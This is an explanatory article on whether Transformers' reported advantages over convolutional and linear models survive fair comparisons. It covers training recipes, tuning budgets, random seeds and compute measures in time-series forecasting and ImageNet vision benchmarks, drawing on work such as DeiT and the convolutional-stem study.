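# Whether Transformers' reported gains over simpler models survive fair comparison in time-series forecasting and vision

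## What a fair comparison between model architectures holds equal

A machine learning model's architecture is the arrangement of computations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a week of electricity readings, into a prediction. Researchers compare architectures by training each one on the same task and scoring it on data not used in training. Researchers at Google designed the Transformer for machine translation in 2017. Within a few years it had spread to image recognition and time-series forecasting, where many papers reported that it made smaller errors than older models. Other researchers then retrained the older models with newer methods, or compared Transformers with very simple models, and found that some of the reported gains shrank and others vanished. Much of the dispute is about what each comparison held equal.

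### What the models compute

Linear models, convolutional networks and Transformers all build their outputs from weighted sums. They differ in how much of the input each sum covers and in how its weights are determined.

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a forecaster with a single linear layer. It multiplies the last L values of a series by a table of weights W with T rows and L columns, X̂ = WX, to predict the next T values in one pass. After training, the weights are the same for every input. With L = 336 and T = 96, the table holds 32,256 weights. If hourly demand repeats from day to day, training can put large weights on the values a whole number of days before each predicted hour, so the forecast becomes an average of earlier days at the same time. The model uses the same table for every variable in the dataset and forecasts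 each variable only from its own past values.

A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small filter, often three pixels by three, across an image. At each position, it outputs a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere in the image. A simple nonlinear function between layers keeps the whole stack from reducing to one linear model. Distant parts of the image influence each other only after several layers. The best-known CNN family is ResNet, from 2015, whose models are named for their number of layers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50).

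A Transformer first cuts its input into pieces called tokens. The Vision Transformer (ViT) uses square patches of the image, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. The Transformer's central operation is self-attention. For each token i, the layer computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every token j. A function called softmax turns these similarities into positive weights a_ij that sum to one. The output for token i is the sum of a_ij · v_j, where v_j is a third vector computed from token j. Every token can therefore draw on every other from the first layer on, and the weights change with the input. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Attention by itself also ignores the order of the tokens, so designers add a code for each position. This is the main reason Zeng and colleagues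 doubt that Transformers suit forecasting, where the order of the values carries most of the information.

### The two standard tests

Vision models are usually tested on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,281,167 labelled training images in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 images for scoring. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of those 50,000 images for which the model's first choice of category is correct, and top-1 error is the percentage it gets wrong. One percentage point is 500 images. A larger set of about 14 million images, ImageNet-21k, is used for pretraining, which means training a model before adapting it to ImageNet-1k.

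Long-term time-series forecasting (LTSF) asks for many future steps at once, usually 96 to 720. The number of past steps a model reads is its look-back window, L, and the number it must predict is the horizon, T. A handful of public datasets carry most of the published results:

| Dataset | Variables | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 and ETTh2 (each) | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour |
| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
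| Traffic | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |

ETT stands for Electricity Transformer Temperature, where "transformer" means the power-grid equipment, not the neural network. Two further versions, ETTm1 and ETTm2, have four times as many time steps. Researchers rescale each variable to mean zero and standard deviation one, then score forecasts by mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE). On that scale, a model that always forecast the average would get an MSE of roughly 1.

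### What a comparison can hold equal

The training recipe is everything about how a network is trained, apart from its architecture: the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), the number of passes through the data, the random distortions applied to training images, and the methods for limiting overfitting (learning accidental patterns in the training set). The recipe strongly affects accuracy. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, found that published ImageNet accuracies for the same ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. A new network that scores 78% could therefore beat ResNet-50 or lose to it, depending on which published result is used for comparison.

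Training recipes include settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers choose by trying several values. The tuning budget is the number of tries each model gets. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, measured how much tuning on the test corpus's own training data improves an LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. With settings carried over from another dataset, an LSTM with 24 million weights reached a perplexity of 76.3 on the Wikitext-2 corpus, where lower perplexity means better prediction of the next word. Tuning on Wikitext-2 lowered it to 65.9.

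Input size is a third thing to match. When Wightman and colleagues tested a trained ResNet-152 on images of 256 by 256 pixels instead of 224 by 224, its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 82.7% with no further training. In forecasting, the equivalent is the length of the look-back window. With hourly data, 96 values cover four days and 336 cover two weeks, so only the longer window contains a full weekly cycle. This choice alone can change how forecasting models rank.

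The amount of training data can differ between models by orders of magnitude. *Visual Transformers* (Wu, Xu et al., 2020) points out that the first Vision Transformer needed up to 300 million images from Google's JFT dataset to outperform competing CNNs. ImageNet-1k has 1.3 million. *ArchSpace* (2026), a protocol for comparing language-model architectures, fixes the training data, validation data and tokenizer, then compares a proposed design with its baseline at five compute budgets.

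Researchers measure compute by parameters (the trained weights), arithmetic operations per input, or running time, and these measures can rank models differently. Wightman and colleagues found that the CNN EfficientNet-B1 has less than a third of ResNet-50's parameters and needs about a sixth of its operations, yet processes fewer images per second on the same graphics card (2,365 against 2,537). A paper that matches models by operations would therefore compare EfficientNet-B1 with different models than a paper that matches them by speed. The choice of measure also affects comparisons of training. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a benchmark of the optimizer Muon, found that Muon did better on all four workloads when every optimizer processed the same amount of data, but that with equal running time the ranking depended on model size and implementation.

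Finally, a fair comparison uses the same code and data to score every model's predictions. Melis and colleagues found that scoring the same word-level models in training-size batches, instead of one sequence at a time, made perplexity worse by 0.3. A baseline number copied from an older paper therefore depends on that paper's scoring choices.

### One recipe for all, or the best recipe for each

Wightman and colleagues write a model's accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the measurement noise. To compare architectures, a researcher must control for T, either by training them all with the same recipe or by giving each the recipe under which it scores highest.

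Training two networks with the same recipe can produce a different winner than training each with its own best recipe. Suppose network A scores 80 under recipe P and 78 under recipe Q, while network B scores 79 and 81. A laboratory that trains both with P finds A better by one point, while a laboratory that trains both with Q finds B better by three. If each network gets its best recipe, B is better by one. Wightman and colleagues found a CNN and a Vision Transformer of similar size whose order on ImageNet reversed with the recipe.

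Training every architecture with the same recipe takes little effort, and outsiders can easily check it. But a recipe tends to suit the network it was developed on and that network's relatives, so sharing one may unintentionally favor one side. Using the best recipe for each architecture comes closer to showing what a user wants to know, which is how good a network can be. Nobody can search all recipes, however, so in practice this means the best recipe found so far. An architecture with ten years of research behind it therefore has an advantage over one with six months. If its published scores date from its early years, though, it is at a disadvantage.

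Methodologists mostly recommend giving models comparable treatment without requiring identical settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a protocol fair if every algorithm "receives a comparable opportunity to perform well". *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, asks researchers who tune their own method extensively to give the baseline the same attention.

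Equal tuning is hard to measure, though. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared logistic regression, a linear model here based on word counts, with a CNN at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. It trained each model with 50 randomly drawn settings and estimated how good the best version would be after any smaller number of tries. The linear model was ahead up to about 10 tries. Beyond that the CNN was ahead, and after all 50 it reached 40.5% against the linear model's 39.8%. Giving both models the same number of tries also favored the CNN in one respect, since each of its training runs took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while the linear model needed 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Dodge and colleagues doubted that there is a simple way to make such a comparison fair, because the two models have different settings to search over and nobody can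 count the years of experience that went into choosing sensible ranges.

A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative. If the model with the smaller budget wins, the result holds, since more tuning could only widen its lead. If the model with the larger budget wins, the architecture, the budget or both may be responsible. A lightly tuned simple baseline beating a heavily tuned Transformer is therefore stronger evidence than the Transformer beating the baseline.

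### Splitting a reported gain into recipe and architecture

In a 2020 paper, Wu and colleagues replaced the last stage of convolutions in four ResNets with Transformer layers that operate on just 16 tokens. The abstract reports that these hybrids raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.6 to 7 points. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the Transformer layers, because it compares the hybrids with published ResNet scores, and the hybrids had a much stronger training recipe: 400 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, heavier distortion of the images, averaging of the weights over training, and distillation, in which the network also learns to imitate another trained network's outputs.

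Wu and colleagues also trained the two smaller ResNets with the new recipe. The published ResNet-18 scored 69.8%, the retrained one 73.8%, and the hybrid 76.8%, so 4.0 points of the hybrid's 7.0-point gain came from the recipe and 3.0 from the architecture. For ResNet-34 the three scores were 73.3%, 77.7% and 79.9%, so 4.4 points came from the recipe and 2.2 from the architecture. In both cases the recipe accounts for more than half of the gain.

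The split is less clean than the subtraction suggests, because Wu and colleagues had also trained the hybrids with the old recipe:

| Top-1 accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | Hybrid | Gap | ResNet-34 | Hybrid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, 90 passes | 69.9 | 72.1 | 2.2 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 1.7 |
| New recipe, 400 passes | 73.8 | 76.8 | 3.0 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 2.2 |
| Gain from the new recipe | 3.9 | 4.7 | | 4.4 | 4.9 | |

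The hybrids gained more from the new recipe than the ResNets did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the hybrids' larger capacity to fit the training set, which makes them overfit under a weak recipe and benefit more from a strong one. For ResNet-18, the gain from the hybrid architecture is therefore 2.2 points under the old recipe and 3.0 under the new one. The new recipe was chosen with the hybrids in mind, and one tuned for the ResNets might have narrowed the gap.

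There is no retrained baseline for ResNet-50 or ResNet-101. The hybrids scored 4.6 and 4.9 points above the published results for those models. If the training recipe had improved ResNet-50 as much as it improved ResNet-34, the architecture would account for only 0.2 of the 4.6 points. Without retraining ResNet-50 with that recipe, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the recipe and how much from the architecture.

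### Seeds, luck and the best of many runs

A model's score varies slightly with the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, the order of the training images and the distortions applied to them. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times, changing only the seed. The accuracies ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a mean of 79.72% and a standard deviation of 0.10. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, observed that vision papers commonly report a single run. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the sampling of the data and the choice of hyperparameters also shift results markedly.

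Reporting only the best run favours whichever model was run more times. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula by which the largest of n draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, or 1.87 for n = 20. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of its 20 runs therefore beats a single run of an identical model by 1.87 × 0.2 ≈ 0.37 points on average. It also wins about 95% of the time, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest and 20 of them belong to the first model.

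The expected gain from reporting the best run instead of the average grows slowly with the number of runs, from 0.23 points for the best of 5 to 0.50 for the best of 100. The formula predicts a best run of about 79.97% from the mean and standard deviation of the hundred ResNet-50 runs, and the actual best was 79.98%.

In real tuning, the tries also use different settings, some of which really are better, so only part of the gain is luck. Dodge and colleagues therefore replaced the bell curve with the observed scores. If P(v) is the share of all tries that scored v or less, the chance that n new tries all score v or less is P(v)ⁿ, and these chances give the expected best score for any n. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's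 Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) then compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. The papers agreed that the winning model can depend on the tuning budget, and disagreed only about how to estimate the curve accurately.

Researchers usually guard against luck by dividing the data three ways. The model learns its weights from the training set, the researcher chooses settings by the score on a validation set, and the published number comes from the test set after all choices are final. If the test score guides the choice, the researcher picks the setting that happens to suit those examples, and the published number includes luck that does not carry over to new data. Across their hundred seeds, Wightman and colleagues found only a limited correlation between accuracy on the usual 50,000 pictures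 and accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a separately collected set, and the best seed on one was not the best on the other.

Keeping tuning data separate from test data is awkward on ImageNet, because its organizers withheld the official test labels. Researchers report scores on the validation pictures instead, and many also tune on them. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small tasks to measure the effect of tuning on test data. For each of eight networks per task, they drew 30 settings, chose the best once by validation score and once by test score, and repeated this 30 times on fresh splits. Choosing by test score inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and by as much as 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with 2,767 examples.

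Fregonara and colleagues found that 18 of 40 models changed rank when one model's score was inflated by tuning on test data and its rivals' scores were not, but only 2 did when all were tuned that way, both in pairs too close to tell apart. This is some reason to trust the rankings in ImageNet tables where every entry was tuned on the same images, and to be wary of tables that mix the two practices. The result does not extend to forecasting, because they tested only classification. They also tried only 30 randomly drawn settings per model.

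### How often baselines go untuned

The best-known early demonstration that reported gains can disappear in a fair comparison comes from Melis and colleagues, though the newer models they tested were not Transformers. By 2017, the reported test perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of text, were 65.4 for the recurrent highway network and 62.4 for a network found by automated search, well ahead of earlier LSTM results such as 69.0. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs 24 million weights and tuned their settings automatically, running about 1,500 trials on one typical LSTM. All three improved, but the LSTM improved by far the most, reaching 58.3 against 59.7 for the searched network and 62.2 for the highway network.

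Melis and colleagues then retrained the best models with other seeds and concluded that a perplexity difference of 1.0 is robust, so the LSTM's lead on this corpus was larger than chance would explain. On a third, larger dataset, the architectures performed almost equally well. They could not rule out that their set-up favored LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily. Melis and colleagues considered this nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. The bias can arise without bad faith, because people spend their effort on the model they are building.

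Readers usually could not tell how much tuning a model had received. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from one 2018 conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported how many settings they had tried.

Similar findings have since come from other fields. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined papers claiming that machine learning solves the equations of fluid flow and related problems faster than standard numerical methods. It found that 60 of 76 such papers had understated the performance of the standard methods, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) extracted results from 885 papers in graph learning, which makes predictions about networks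 such as molecules or citations. In 67.1% of the papers it analyzed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already published for the same method. This measure favors the critics, because one such result is enough to count a paper with many baselines, and some mismatches may reflect different test conditions. The share of individual results that were significantly worse reached 29.6% on the worst dataset.

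In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system, Claude Opus 5, write the missing baselines for 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from studies that had each introduced a deep-learning method in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. The AI's scripts could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors, with no pretrained weights. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical script matched or beat the published method. The baselines were only relatively simple, since more than half of the scored scripts used boosted decision trees and nearly a third used neural-network software. For most tasks, the AI could also read the published score it had to reach.

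## Vision Transformers and convolutional networks under one protocol, 2020 to 2021

Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer in October 2020 in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020). They reported that it slightly outscored the best CNNs after training on about 300 million labelled images, but fell well short of them after training on ImageNet-1k alone. By June 2021, two groups at Facebook had trained Vision Transformers and CNNs on ImageNet with similar recipes. The plain Vision Transformer came much closer to the CNNs than in 2020, but without a large pretraining set it still trailed the best of them at most model sizes.

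### The 2020 claim

In the name ViT-L/16, L stands for "Large" (307 million weights) and 16 is the side of each image patch in pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained this model on Google's JFT dataset and then on ImageNet-1k, where it reached 87.76% top-1 accuracy. They mainly compared it with BiT-L, a very wide 152-layer ResNet that several of them had already trained on JFT, which scored 87.54%. The larger ViT-H/14 reached 88.55%. Noisy Student, the CNN that then held the ImageNet record, scored 88.4%, and a slightly improved version scored 88.5%.

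These margins are about 0.2 points or less, so the more striking claim was about training compute. Training ViT-L/16 on JFT took 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips, while BiT-L took 9,900, almost 15 times as many. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that the training schedule, the optimizer and other settings also affect this figure. To isolate the effect of architecture, they trained seven ResNets, six Vision Transformers and five hybrids on JFT with the same optimizer, for 7 or 14 passes through the data, and counted the operations in each run. At about 200 billion billion operations, ViT-L/32 reached 84.4% on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 of double width reached 82.1%. On average over five datasets, Vision Transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for the same accuracy. Even allowing for the difference between counting operations and counting chip time, this advantage is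 much smaller than 15-fold.

The choice of optimizer could have lowered the ResNets' accuracy. Researchers usually train ResNets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but this study used Adam, which adapts the step size to each weight. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the two optimizers on two networks. Switching from Adam to SGD raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 77.5% to 78.2% but lowered that of a double-width ResNet-152 from 85.0% to 84.4%. ViT-B/32, which needs about as much compute as ResNet-50, scored 80.7%, so SGD would have cut its lead over ResNet-50 from 3.2 points to 2.5.

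CNNs outperformed Vision Transformers when ImageNet-1k was the only training data. ViT-B/16, with 86 million weights, reached 77.9% accuracy, and the larger ViT-L/16 only 76.5%. *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* (Houlsby and Weissenborn, 2020), Google's announcement of the Vision Transformer, reported 85.8% for the best CNN trained without extra data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the two Vision Transformers to 84.0% and 85.2%, about level with BiT ResNets.

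Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed the pattern to the assumptions built into convolutions, that neighboring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples. To support this explanation, they trained models on random subsets of JFT. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet-50 on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. However, they deliberately used the same settings for every subset, without adding regularization for the smaller ones, so the experiment could not show whether a better training recipe could make up for having less data.

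### Heavier augmentation in place of extra data

Two months later, in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) introduced DeiT-B. It kept the architecture of ViT-B/16 and was trained on ImageNet-1k alone for the same 300 epochs (passes through the data), but they changed the rest of the training recipe. The new recipe randomly changed colors and shapes in the training images, blended pairs of images and their labels (mixup), pasted a rectangle of one image into another (CutMix), and blanked out random regions. It also skipped random layers during training (stochastic depth) and included several distorted copies of each image in the same batch (repeated augmentation).

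DeiT-B reached 81.8% on 224-by-224-pixel images and 83.1% after further training at 384 by 384. The original result for the same architecture, 77.9%, also used 384-pixel images, so the new training recipe added 5.2 points. An earlier open-source recipe had already raised the model's accuracy to 79.35%.

The gain depended on many details of the training recipe. When Touvron and colleagues replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with SGD, accuracy at 224 pixels fell from 81.8% to 74.5%. Without mixup and CutMix it was 75.8%, and without repeated augmentation it was 76.5%. Training failed when they removed either random blanking (4.3% accuracy) or stochastic depth (3.4%). They suspected that the other settings no longer suited the changed recipe.

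They also trained four CNNs from the RegNetY family with a similar procedure, because they needed one as a teacher for distillation. The three whose speed they reported did about as well as the Transformers or better:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Images per second | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 | 940 | 79.8 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 21 | 1,157 | 80.0 |
| RegNetY-8GF | 39 | 592 | 81.7 |
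| DeiT-B | 86 | 292 | 81.8 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 84 | 335 | 82.9 |

RegNetY-8GF nearly matched DeiT-B's accuracy with less than half the weights and twice the speed, and a CNN of the same size as DeiT-B beat it by 1.1 points. Touvron and colleagues' best result, 85.2%, came from a DeiT-B trained for 1,000 epochs to imitate RegNetY-16GF and then run on 384-pixel images. This result shows how accurate a Transformer can become with a CNN as its teacher, but it is not evidence that attention beats convolution, because no CNN received the same treatment.

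The same comparison used old published figures for the ResNets, such as 76.2% for ResNet-50. DeiT-S, a model of similar size, seems to gain 3.6 points over that figure.

### The patchify stem and its replacement

DeiT showed that a Vision Transformer could do well on ImageNet-1k, but only with one kind of optimizer and a carefully balanced training recipe. CNNs train well under a wide range of conditions. Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, attributed much of this difference to the Vision Transformer's first layer.

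The first layer of a Vision Transformer, called the stem, turns pixels into tokens. A plain Vision Transformer takes a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three color values each, 768 numbers in all, and multiplies them by a weight matrix to get one token. This is the same as a convolution with a 16 by 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time (a stride of 16), so its positions don't overlap. Xiao and colleagues call this the patchify stem. CNNs normally begin with several overlapping 3 by 3 filters that move two pixels at a time.

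The replacement follows that CNN practice. In the model with about 4 billion operations per image, four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2 shrink the image from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14 positions on a side, while the number of values at each position grows from 48 to 384. A final 1×1 convolution adjusts each position separately. The output is 14 × 14 = 196 tokens of 384 values, the same size as the patchify stem's output, so the Transformer layers that follow need no change.

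The new stem needs 435 million operations per image, against 58 million for the old one. Xiao and colleagues offset most of the increase by removing one of the model's twelve Transformer blocks. Each block, an attention layer with the small network that follows it, needs about 325 million operations. The model with the new stem needs 4.0 billion operations in total and takes 3.9 minutes per epoch on a server with eight graphics cards, compared with 3.9 billion and 3.8 minutes for the model with the old stem. Xiao and colleagues did the same at three other sizes and named the models by operation count, so ViT-4GF needs about 4 billion operations (gigaflops, or GF) per image.

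After 50 epochs, the ViT-4GF had a top-1 error of 27.7% with the patchify stem and 24.0% with the convolutional stem. Xiao and colleagues also built four intermediate stems, which began with small convolutions but still ended with a non-overlapping patch layer. Their errors rose from 24.3% with the smallest patches to 26.2% with patches of 16 by 16. Adding the normalization and nonlinearity of a CNN to the patchify stem did not help. The large non-overlapping step therefore seems to raise the error, though Xiao and colleagues had no theory of why such a small change matters so much.

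### Sensitivity to schedule, optimizer and settings

Xiao and colleagues compared RegNetY with two kinds of Vision Transformer, the plain ViT and a version with a convolutional stem, at about 1, 4 and 16 to 18 billion operations. They trained each model for 50, 100, 200 and 400 epochs and treated its 400-epoch result as close to its best. After 50 epochs, the plain ViT-1GF was about 10 points worse than after 400, and the version with the convolutional stem was about 6 points worse. RegNetY converged faster than either.

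Xiao and colleagues then repeated these runs with both AdamW and SGD. The choice of optimizer changed RegNetY's results by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is within the noise. The plain Vision Transformer did up to 10 points worse with SGD than with AdamW, and the gap was widest for larger models and longer schedules. In long runs with SGD it often failed to converge, and they then plotted its best result from a shorter schedule. With the convolutional stem, the gap between the optimizers shrank to less than 0.2 points for the larger models on long schedules.

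The last test measured sensitivity to the learning rate, which is the size of each training step, and weight decay, which is how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero. For each model and optimizer, Xiao and colleagues drew 64 random pairs of these settings, ranging from an eighth of a good value to four times it, and trained for 50 epochs with each pair. With SGD, about 60% of the runs of ViT-18GF with the convolutional stem came within 4 points of the best result. Fewer than 20% of the plain ViT-18GF runs did, and most did not converge. With AdamW, the version with the convolutional stem tolerated poor choices about as well as RegNetY.

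A tuning budget that is ample for a CNN can therefore leave a plain Vision Transformer well short of its best. Xiao and colleagues trained the plain ViT-4GF for 400 epochs with the learning rate that had worked best in 50-epoch runs and got an error of 20.5%. Half that learning rate and slightly more weight decay gave 19.6%, although the two settings had been nearly equal after 100 epochs, at 23.2% and 23.3%. Researchers often tune on short runs to save compute, and here that would have raised the Transformer's error by 0.9 points.

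The same sensitivity complicates DeiT's findings about which parts of the recipe matter. Touvron and colleagues found that training collapsed without stochastic depth. Xiao and colleagues left it out of the same recipe, used about ten times the weight decay, and got an error of 19.2%.

### Best scores under a shared protocol

For the main comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained every model for 400 epochs with the same augmentation (automatically chosen distortions, mixup, CutMix and slightly softened labels) and the same averaging of the weights over training. The optimizer settings were a compromise between using one recipe for all models and finding the best recipe for each. All CNNs used SGD with the same learning rate and weight decay. The Vision Transformers all used AdamW, with one learning rate and weight decay for every model except the largest, for which the researchers tried a few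 values and picked a better pair.

They also pretrained many of the models on ImageNet-21k for 90 epochs and then trained them on ImageNet-1k for another 20. For this they reused the ImageNet-1k recipe without searching for better settings. The table gives a selection of the results from Xiao and colleagues, as top-1 error in percent:

| Model | Operations (billions) | Minutes per epoch | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs | With ImageNet-21k |
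|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 15.0 | 10.7 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 4.1 | 7.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 18.4 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 15.5 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| RegNetY-32GF | 31.1 | 35.1 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| RegNetZ-4GF | 4.0 | 12.9 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 16.6 | – |
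| Plain ViT-4GF | 3.9 | 3.8 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Plain ViT-18GF | 17.5 | 11.5 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 16.4 |
| Plain ViT-36GF | 35.9 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 15.1 |
| ViT-4GF, convolutional stem | 4.0 | 3.9 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| ViT-18GF, convolutional stem | 17.7 | 11.4 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 15.1 |
| ViT-36GF, convolutional stem | 35.0 | 18.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 14.2 |

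The retrained ResNet-50 reaches 79.3% accuracy, 3.1 points above the published figure in the DeiT comparison. A small plain Vision Transformer still beats it on a long schedule, but by 1.1 points rather than DeiT-S's apparent 3.6. The ResNet's old training recipe accounted for more than two thirds of that apparent lead. The plain ViT-4GF is 1.7 points behind RegNetY-4GF, a newer CNN with the same number of operations.

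Without extra data, the plain Vision Transformer stops improving with size, and ViT-36GF is slightly worse than ViT-18GF. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improves the largest plain Vision Transformer by 3.1 points and RegNetY-32GF by 0.9. This agrees with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' finding that Transformers benefit more from large datasets. In every family, the smallest models do worse with this pretraining than when trained on ImageNet-1k alone for 400 epochs.

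The convolutional stem lowers the 400-epoch error by 0.9 to 1.4 points in the three sizes listed. The stem accounts for about a tenth of the operations in ViT-4GF, so most of the model is still a Transformer. But the best network in the table combines convolutions with attention, so its result supports using a few convolutions as much as using attention.

### The winner depends on the schedule and on the measure of cost

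ResNet-50 and the plain ViT-4GF need about the same number of operations and nearly the same time per epoch. After 100 epochs, the ResNet has the lower error, 22.5% against 23.3%, but the Transformer leads by 0.4 points after 200 epochs and by 1.1 after 400. Otherwise identical comparisons could therefore favor different models if one trained for 100 epochs, once a common choice, and the other for 400. A better learning rate probably would not have put the Transformer ahead at 100 epochs, because settings tuned on 50-epoch runs still gave it 23.2% error.

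The comparison depends just as much on whether models are matched by operations or by training time. RegNetY-4GF clearly beats the plain ViT-4GF at almost the same number of operations, with an error 1.7 points lower. But it takes 7.6 minutes per epoch instead of 3.8. A ResNet-152 can train for an epoch in the same 7.6 minutes and has a slightly lower error (17.7%), though it needs nearly three times as many operations.

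The result changes again when the models are compared by total training time. On Xiao and colleagues' server, 400 epochs of the plain ViT-4GF and 200 epochs of RegNetY-4GF each take 1,520 minutes, after which the Transformer's error is 19.6% and the CNN's is 18.3%. ViT-4GF with the convolutional stem reaches 18.6% in 1,560 minutes. RegNetY is therefore the better choice when training is the main expense, though someone who spends more on running the finished model might prefer the Transformer for its speed.

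The number of operations predicts running time poorly because a graphics card often spends more time moving numbers to and from memory than calculating with them. In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021) counted activations, the values that a network's convolutional layers output. Among enlarged versions of the same CNN, running time had a correlation of at least 0.99 with activations and 0.81 with operations. Xiao and colleagues included Transformers and found correlations of 0.93 with activations, 0.75 with operations and 0.71 with the number of weights. The CNN EfficientNet-B4 is an extreme case. It needs 4.4 billion operations, about as many as RegNetY-4GF, but outputs more than three times as many activations and takes 19.4 minutes per epoch.

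Speed comparisons also disagree. Touvron and colleagues timed finished models on one V100, the type of graphics card that Xiao and colleagues used for training. RegNetY-4GF processed 1,157 images per second and DeiT-S 940, so the CNN was 23% faster. In Xiao and colleagues' measurements, the CNN took twice as long per epoch as the Transformer of similar size. The first test timed predictions and the second timed training, and they used different software. Xiao and colleagues' RegNetY also reads larger images, and their ViT-4GF is a slightly slimmed-down DeiT-S. On Touvron and colleagues' timings, RegNetY-4GF is both faster and more accurate than DeiT-S, so there is no trade-off between speed and accuracy.

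Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, found similar reversals across published ImageNet results. EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of weights or operations, while Swin Transformers, a variant of the Vision Transformer, had the best accuracy at a given speed. Matching models by weights is especially misleading for Vision Transformers. ViT-B has about 87 million weights whether its patches are 8 or 32 pixels wide, but it needs 78.5 billion operations with the small patches and 4.4 billion with the large ones. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure. They also warn against ranking architectures by training time, because the result depends on the whole training recipe and a slower model's recipe may never have been tuned for speed. This warning applies to the 1,520-minute comparison above, since Xiao and colleagues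 did not tune any model for a fixed training budget.

Fewer operations still don't guarantee higher speed on newer hardware. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports that on an A100 graphics card, ViT-B/16 processes 3,490 images per second at 16.9 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-B5 processes 1,671 at 2.4 billion.

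### Two conclusions checked against the results

Xiao and colleagues write that RegNetY and ResNet outperform the plain Vision Transformer "across the board" in error against time per epoch when all are trained only on ImageNet-1k. This holds for the two larger Vision Transformers. ResNet-200, for example, is faster per epoch than the plain ViT-18GF and has a lower error, 17.6% against 17.9%. At the smallest size, the plain ViT-1GF has a much higher error than RegNetY-1GF, 27.7% against 21.5%, but RegNetY-1GF takes slightly longer per epoch.

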